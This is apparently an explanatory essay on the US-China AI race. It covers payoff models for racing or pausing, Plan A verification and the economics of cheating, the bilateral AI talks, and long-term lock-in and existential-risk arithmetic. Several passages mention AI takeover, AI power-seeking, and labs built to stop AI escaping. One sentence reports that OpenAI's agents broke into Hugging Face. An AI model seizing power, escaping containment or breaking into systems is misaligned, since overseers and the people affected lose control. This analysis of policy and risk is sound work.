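Aschenbrenner treats the risk of losing control of AI as a reason to lead the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that his assumptions make loss of control both worse and more likely. Losing control of an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be terrible. And for the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve very suddenly, leaving researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control.

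Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Better models may help them work faster, but competition draws people and computing power away from safety. Tests for dangerous behaviour are much less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one.

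A race can still look rational to a state that puts its own survival first. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence, although doing so might kill everyone.

The example leaves out war. Suppose an American project might first provoke a war that Washington considers equally bad. If the chance of war is 5%, the total risk of building is 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), still below the 20% risk of holding back. If the chance is 15%, the total risk is 23.5%, and the United States should hold back. The decision reverses at about an 11% chance of war, so a country can't tell whether racing makes it safer without estimating that chance.

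Both papers also present the choice in payoff tables. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use theirs to rank the options and to check whether racing is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. They warn against relying on anything more than the order of the numbers. Katzke and Futerman use theirs to illustrate a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back too.

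The table below compares these payoffs, with higher numbers better for the state making the choice. The last column is an added calculation that appears in neither paper. It shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back has the higher expected value, if the numbers are taken literally.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Hold back if the chance that the rival will is above |
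|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| With the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage added | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never (a tie at 100%) |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

(Read in the usual order, Katzke and Futerman's table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone. The figures here follow their text.)

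Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third version. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing is still just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. Their conclusion depends on the further argument that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The conclusion would also follow if a joint race were worse than domination by the rival, which they think possible because a race could end in extinction.

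Katzke and Futerman assume that even winning alone is dangerous, so their figures favour restraint much more strongly. A state might lose control of its AI or provoke a war, and the few people in charge of a successful project might take power at home. The numbers are only illustrations, but anyone who wants to race has to explain why winning alone would be better than neither side trying.

MAIM would give safety researchers more time if it worked. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to aim for a risk near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that competing states would instead accept a risk above 10%. But a long standoff encourages each state to build AI that is good at spying on its rival, sabotaging it and resisting its attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could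 strengthen AI's tendency to seek power, which makes it hard to control.

### Whether the risk of war is underestimated

Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that fear of a rival's AI will start a war. An attack on data centres in the near future seems unlikely. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, the American lead is small, and neither government behaves as if a few months will decide its survival. The United States even sells China some advanced chips.

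However, that is a reason to expect peace under present policy, not under a crash programme to win. The more seriously governments take the idea of a decisive advantage, the more reason the government that is behind has for attacking. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without a preventive war. Supporters of racing therefore underestimate the risk of war, because they count the advantage as a benefit of winning but ignore how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to it. Even a small increase in that risk matters. If a programme added one percentage point to the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people, the expected number of deaths would rise by a million.

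AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists the US Departments of Energy and Defense, Anthropic and several large foundations among the funders of research on AI and nuclear war. But the research it describes is about whether AI systems are prone to choose nuclear war. That is useful to know if generals ask chatbots for advice, but it is little help in predicting whether a president would bomb a data centre to stop a rival from getting ahead.

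## Plan A and the US-China talks on AI

The United States and China could also agree to develop AI more slowly. Neither would have to win a race or sabotage the other's data centres, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for such an agreement. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit what their companies build.

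### How Plan A would work

Like *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story, but the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The American government in the story makes only good decisions, while China behaves as the group thinks it really would, which includes cheating when that pays. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Gan gives the main dates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026):

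- **2029:** The two countries agree not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies go on training and selling AI, but only below a ceiling on its capabilities, which both governments raise at the same rate.
- **2035:** Development pauses at about the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these AI systems work on how to make more powerful AI safe, inside data centres built to stop them escaping.
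- **2040:** Development restarts, and superintelligence soon follows. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

Alexander thinks China could plausibly sign. It shares many American fears about AI, and because it is behind, it would benefit from an agreement that enforced parity. But the United States would be giving up a lead, which gives it a reason to refuse.

He also explains why the pause isn't longer. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide. A long pause also leaves the world exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

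Others want to wait much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. The AI Futures Project also describes a longer pause, called Plan S. In the discussion under the announcement, a team member concedes that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

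### Finding the chips and seeing what they do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and sales records would help trace the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them in.

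Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from ordinary use without learning the other side's secrets. Alexander thinks the technology for this could be ready in one to two years. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

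Friedman also disputes the claim that the agreement would be "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. The two governments would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes, and each would have to believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy. He is right that some trust would remain, but trusting a camera that both sides have examined is much easier than trusting a rival's word. Military sites are a more serious problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that governments may refuse to open data centres that hold military secrets, even if they have nothing forbidden there.

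Some critics of Plan A say that tracking chips would require a surveillance state. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Watching a few thousand industrial buildings is indeed very different from watching the population. The objection is stronger against limits on research, which might involve tracking individual scientists and regularly interviewing them about their work, as Barnett discusses.

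Some limits on research are probably unavoidable, though. Suppose a country hides 1.5% of its chips, or about one in 67. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, the hidden chips could match what all the country's chips can do today after less than four years (3^3.8 ≈ 65), and at the fast end, after about one year. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is hard to reconcile with these rates unless the agreement also slows progress in algorithms, as Plan A is meant to do.

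The timing of a pause also matters. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. He therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from training such models, including any that could automate AI research. Under Plan A, companies would build such models before the pause began. Inspectors would then have to guard the existing models as well as watch for new training, and a single stolen copy could undermine the agreement.

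### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan extends his work on racing companies to two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. A pause helps in his simulations because both countries keep doing safety research during it. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race. It falls to 27% if they pause together for 12 months, 7% for 24 months and 2.3% for 36 months. For these figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

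However, each country could gain by advancing in secret. In Gan's example, the follower makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader and the rest through its own research. As the gap narrows, it has less to learn from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If the follower cheats, the leader has those 12 months to find out and restart.

The longer both sides honor the pause, the less time a follower would need to catch up by cheating. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that began cheating at the start would catch up in 12 months. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7.

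Whether the pause survives depends on what cheating is worth. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. A country caught in time gets 1, because its rival restarts. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when:

- 2.5 ≥ *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2
- *p* ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 32%

Inspectors therefore need only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. But the less time they have, the harder they must look. If they would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and have *w* months to do so, their chance of success is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383.

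Gan assumes that monitoring at level *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race (2.5 − 1), so neither will accept monitoring above 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056. At that level, the shortest workable response time is 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

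| Change to Gan's example | Catch-up time needed | Pause can last until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |
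| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 months | Never worthwhile |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. The follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement made the follower keep up, the simulated chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk he assumes when calculating the payoffs, which raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring.

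Halving the cost of monitoring lets the countries buy twice as much, so they can manage with half the response time. The agreement then doesn't break down at month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and anyone who started cheating after month 31.8 wouldn't catch up before then.

### How far to trust the 18.9 months

Gan chose these inputs as illustrations and did not estimate them. He says no evidence shows how much each country values survival or control. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

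Different inputs give very different dates. When Gan replaces the risks in his payoffs with the much higher ones from his simulations, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous, so the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he bases the risks on a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, a pause is worth less and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

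A 32% chance of detection would also worry most governments, because a cheat would still succeed about two times in three. To cut the cheat's chance of success to one in ten at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to make discoveries six times as often (2.303 ÷ 0.383). At Gan's prices, the pause would then cost each country about 5.2 but be worth only 1.5 to it.

He may be too pessimistic about being overtaken, though. In his main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The limit of 18.9 months therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

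Plan A's pause would last 60 months, longer than any limit in the table. But the cheating country in Gan's model can use its ordinary research programme, whereas under Plan A it would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. With 1.5% of its computing power, its own research would run at about an eighth of the normal speed in Gan's model (√0.015 ≈ 0.12). If every new chip also went to an inspected site, the secret programme's computing power would stop growing, and the response time would shrink only as algorithms improved. Tracking new chips may therefore do more to preserve a pause than inspecting known data centres more closely.

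In the last row of the table, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost, although one could start if monitoring cost half as much. American export controls may therefore give the United States more time to respond to cheating, but they may also give China another reason not to sign.

### What the two governments have agreed

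So far, Washington and Beijing have not tried to negotiate a pause.

| Meeting | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First government talks on AI risks, with no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi agree to set up a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
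| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A promise of more cooperation and, according to the US, an understanding on military AI |

The new dialogue grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that officials first discussed AI during a September round of trade negotiations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at the summit later that month, the two sides agreed that the dialogue would meet by November. The Express Tribune reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which does not suggest that Beijing sees it as a way to slow down.

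*America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning in June. He was friendlier in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the US-China dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

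Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. At the summit, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

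Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the account of China's state news agency, in which Xi speaks more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. A written agreement would still be hard to enforce, because an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is technically involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments set clear limits.

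### Why a warning is easier to agree than a limit

Reporting incidents and limiting development address different dangers. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could use the new channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might stop Beijing from retaliating. The channel would not make the break-in less likely, and it would not help until somebody realised whose agents were responsible.

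A country can also give a warning without losing ground in the race or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. A limit on development requires both concessions, so the two governments' quick agreement to share warnings is little evidence of whether they would accept a limit. The shared testing methods that Bessent described could make AI safer, but each country would still decide for itself what to do when a model failed a test.

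### Pacing AI at home

Some American companies have proposed going further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of AI development, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

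On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. These measures might catch careless work, but they don't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

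Outside evaluators could later help with an international agreement, because they would already know how to check what a company was training. But China would be unlikely to trust auditors chosen by American companies and would want its own inspectors, which Plan A provides for.

Critics suspect that leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. A freeze on all development would help them do that. A limit on only the most powerful models would be harder to explain as self-protection, because smaller rivals could keep catching up while the leaders waited.

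China has already dismissed American calls for restraint. It has a similar complaint, because Amodei would keep the export controls during a slowdown. Plan A offers China much more, including joint control of the chip supply. But an American president who boasts of leading the world in AI and opposes "any form of globalist regulation" would be very hard to persuade.

### Safety without a treaty

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks a binding agreement is probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and they would exchange information that helps both. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese regulators have spent four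 years running a compulsory registration and testing system.

Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a method that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable is worth sharing, even with an adversary. He also thinks regular talks would reveal whether the other side understood a risk. Chinese officials might falsely claim to test for a danger, but they would struggle to discuss the tests in detail if they had never thought about them. Without any contact, each government would assume the other was ignoring safety and would have less reason to be careful itself.

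He doesn't want China to get American chips in exchange for promises about safety, because a government that treats safety as a concession won't work hard at it. That is good advice for an exchange of testing methods, but it would be harder to follow in negotiations over a pause, where China would be giving up its chance to catch up and would surely want something in return.

Sheehan's approach is close to what the two governments are already doing, and he admits that it might not be enough. Its main weakness is that it does nothing to make a pause possible later, if one country's tests reveal a danger that neither can manage. Barnett warns that the chance to pause may disappear before governments decide they need it, because smuggled and scattered chips are hard to recover and nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively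 few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Governments could now start recording where those chips go, at little cost and without first agreeing on whether to slow down.

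## What different ends to the race would mean for the long-term future

If an agreement like Plan A held, the race would end in shared rules for AI. It could also end in other ways, and some of them might outlast every government in history. There are five broad possibilities:

- **Extinction or AI rule:** everyone dies, or AI systems with goals of their own run the world.
- **Dominance by one state:** one country gains a decisive strategic advantage and governs through institutions that still involve many people.
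- **Rule by a small group:** a few people control the most powerful AI, after a coup or because everyone else has gradually lost influence.
- **Lasting competition:** several powers have very advanced AI, and none can dominate the others.
- **A negotiated order:** the powers agree on rules for AI and a way to enforce them.

How long each outcome lasts matters as much as how good or bad it is. A tyranny that falls after 30 years ruins the lives of one or two generations, but one that lasts a million years would shape the lives of nearly everyone who ever lives.

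### How AI could keep a regime in power

Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make extreme forms of it possible. In their view, an institution that already dominated the world could use AGI to pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, though they do not claim that this is likely.

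Regimes have often fallen for reasons that AGI could remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, but a government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but AI systems don't age. Soldiers sometimes join rebellions, but AI soldiers would not if their makers had succeeded in making them loyal.

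The institution would also have to keep its goals from changing. A written constitution can't cover cases its drafters didn't foresee. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the founders could store a whole AI mind that understands their aims, and that their successors could start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. Several copies could vote to guard against errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time, and with five copies, 0.001%. If copies were stored in many places, some would also survive any local disaster.

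Those in power could use AI surveillance to deal with opponents. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, an AI that watched one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year, slightly more than US GDP per person. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. By 2032, the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year.

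It is less certain that AI systems could keep their goals while learning about a changing world. Voting among copies of an AI helps only if the copies make different mistakes, and a new argument could persuade them all at once. A cautious regime could forbid its AI to consider such arguments, or even stop all technological progress, but then it might not leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

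The founders would also need to give AI the right goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for a dominant institution than for companies in a race, because it would need only human-level AI and could run slow, expensive checks. If nobody solves the problem in time, they expect AI with the wrong goals to take over, rather than a return to normal politics.

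In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky admits that his case for this century's importance relies on lock-in without an in-depth technical report to support it. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, though nobody can test a prediction about the next million years.

Even if lock-in is possible, most leaders may not want to bind their successors forever. Finnveden and colleagues reply that over a long enough period, lock-in has to happen only once. If society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it could never leave, the cumulative chance would reach 63% after 1,000 years and 99% after about 4,600. This reasoning assumes that such states exist, so it isn't evidence that they do.

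### How long each end could last

Extinction is permanent without anyone having to maintain it. AI rulers could stay in power by copying themselves and preserving their goals, although AI systems with different goals might fight one another.

A dominant state could last because no other country could challenge it, but its policies need not be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist all changes except those it accepts, such as the results of votes. A democracy that dominated the world could therefore correct its mistakes, which would be much harder for a state without free elections. In either case, people in other countries would have no vote.

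A small group would have more reason than most states to seek lock-in, since it would otherwise have to fear its own supporters. The group might also be fragile, because a few people can quarrel or change their minds. Longer lives might not keep its members in power much longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. However, that estimate is based on dictators who depended on human generals.

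Competition is probably the least stable of the five ends, because it stops as soon as one power wins, all of them agree or a war destroys them. If the combined chance of these events were 1% a year, competition would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. Expansion into space could make competition permanent, since groups that spread out in different directions might be too far apart for anyone to govern them all.

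A negotiated order could last if the powers jointly designed AI systems to enforce their compromise. Some permanent rules would be welcome, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. But the powers could make a bad bargain permanent, for example one that protected each government from its own citizens. Whoever controlled the enforcement system might also use it to take power.

### The number of people who could live

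The usual argument that these outcomes matter more than anything else comes from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, so if each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Bostrom estimates that if computers could run conscious human minds, there could be 10³⁸ lives per century. Both figures assume technology that may never exist, but his argument requires only that the true number be enormous.

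Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though on the lower estimate each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as a delay of 10 million years (0.01 × 1 billion).

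Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on anyone leaving Earth. In a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes to criticise, Bostrom puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would therefore save at least 100 million lives on average (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸). He recommends maxipok, a rule to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

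### Surviving but missing most of the value

Maxipok does not distinguish between a barely acceptable future and a nearly perfect one. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that most of the value may lie between those two. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates the chance that we survive this century from the quality of the future if we do. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) multiplies them to get the expected value of the future.

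MacAskill's example uses an 80% chance of survival and a future that achieves 10% of its possible value. He says both figures are close to his own views.

- Expected value now: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- With certain survival: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02
- With the best possible future if we survive: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72

By this measure, the shortfall after survival is a loss 36 times as large as the risk of not surviving. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating the risk.

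The figure of 36 comes from comparing complete success at each kind of work, which nobody expects to achieve. The difference is smaller for partial improvements. In this example, one percentage point of survival is worth 0.001 (0.01 × 0.1) and one point of quality is worth 0.008 (0.8 × 0.01), so work on survival is still the better choice if raising quality by one point is more than eight times as hard as raising survival by one point. MacAskill considers the difficulty of raising quality the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

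His 10% is also open to dispute. He argues that a society could seem wonderful to us and still fall far short of what is possible, for instance because it treats digital minds badly. Someone who thinks a future is nearly ideal once everyone in it lives well would choose a much higher figure. At 90%, the expected loss is 0.08 from the shortfall and 0.18 from the risk of not surviving, so survival matters more.

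MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so he doesn't propose a blueprint for it. He wants society to reach "viatopia", a condition from which it can guide itself towards very good outcomes. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, different moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many options were still open. A negotiated order could come close to viatopia if it left room for change. Rule by a small group would probably be much further from it, even if the group kept everyone safe and rich.

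### How racing changes the odds

An outcome tree can combine the chance of survival with the quality of each end. The figures here are imaginary. Suppose that a country decides to race against one rival:

- People lose control of AI: 30%
- People keep control: 70%
  - One side gains a lasting advantage: 35%
    - The home country dominates: 15%
    - The rival dominates: 10%
    - A small group rules: 10%
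  - Nobody gains a lasting advantage: 35%
    - Competition continues: 30%
    - The powers negotiate an order: 5%

The country could instead slow down alone or seek an agreement. Either would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but would also give the rival a better chance of winning, because the rival might keep racing or cheat on the agreement. The table rates each end of the race from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible future, except for the rival's victory, which is left open because people disagree most about its value.

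| End | Value | Race | Slow down alone | Seek an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or AI rule | 0 | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| Home country dominates | 40 | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| Rival dominates | ? | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Small group rules | 10 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Lasting competition | 30 | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| Negotiated order | 50 | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Compared with seeking an agreement, racing makes the home country's victory more likely by 9 points and the rival's less likely by 8. It also adds 10 points to the chance of extinction or AI rule and takes 19 from the chance of a negotiated order. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the rival's victory would be:

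| Value of the rival's victory | Race | Slow down alone | Seek an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (as good as winning) | 22.5 | 25.8 | 29.6 |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 18.5 | 15.8 | 22.4 |
| −60 (much worse than extinction) | 12.5 | 0.8 | 11.6 |

Racing is the worst policy if the rival's victory is valued above 18, and the best if it is valued below about −49. Someone who expects that victory to bring a permanent tyranny full of suffering could value it that low, but not someone who merely prefers to live under their own government, since most people under bad governments would still rather live than die.

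These thresholds also depend on the value of the negotiated order and on how much racing adds to the danger. If the negotiated order were worth only 30, the same as competition, racing would be best whenever the rival's victory was even slightly worse than extinction. If racing carried only a 20% chance of losing control, and its other outcomes became proportionally more likely, it would be best when the rival's victory was worth less than about −19. So two people may both think the rival's rule would be terrible and still disagree about racing, because only one of them expects an agreement to produce anything better than a standoff.

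### Whether the future is really so large

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023, later published in *Ethics*), Thorstad argues that many calculations greatly overestimate the value of preventing extinction. Thorstad says they confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over the whole future, ignore the other risks that remain, and neglect how population changes. For example, if fewer people are born than the calculations assume, the future contains fewer lives even if humanity survives.

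The remaining risks can greatly reduce the expected benefit of lowering this century's risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% per century and 10 billion people live in each century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about ten centuries in total, for a total of 100 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 1,000 lives on average (10⁻⁸ × 10¹¹) instead of 100 million.

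If every century carries the same risk, removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of lives, however high or low the risk is, because the danger would return in the next. People who think that every century will be dangerous therefore have less reason to expect an enormous future. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years requires an average risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century.

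However, a constant risk is a strong assumption. The people who worry most about AI usually think that this century is unusually dangerous, and that a civilisation that survives it could become much safer. Lock-in is one way this might happen, since a stable institution could prevent wars and ban the most dangerous weapons. If there is a 1% chance that humanity reaches such safety and goes on to have 10¹⁶ lives, the tiny cut in risk is worth about a million lives (0.01 × 10⁸). That is a hundredth of Bostrom's figure but a thousand times the figure under a constant risk.

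Nobody has data for the 1% figure, so Thorstad is right that the assumptions behind the largest estimates need defending. Those estimates are a poor basis for deciding exactly how much to spend on safety, but his objection doesn't show that the long-term future has little value.

### What delay costs people alive today

Some people reject the whole calculation because they think we have moral obligations only to people who are alive now or soon will be. On this view, preventing a happy life from beginning harms nobody. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, and Jones's main estimate of the value of safety counts only those deaths. But the 10¹⁶ future lives that extinction would prevent would not count, and Bostrom accepted in 2003 that reducing existential risk might then be roughly as important as fighting poverty or disease. He also noted that people who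 hold this view have a reason to hurry, because advanced technology might save their lives only if it arrives before they die.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and ageing.

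His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

- (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40
- *x* < 97%

The 97% figure is not a sensible limit for policy, and Bostrom doesn't offer it as one. An average can hide how few people benefit. If 97% of people died and the other 3% lived for 1,400 more years, average remaining life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to 42. The result also depends on a huge medical advance. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

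Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. The best delay, in years, is:

- ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)) ÷ *r*

Here *p* is the risk at the start, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* measures how quickly the risk falls. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, *r* is 0.693 and the best delay is about 2.6 years. The formula gives these delays for other cases:

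| Risk at the start | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
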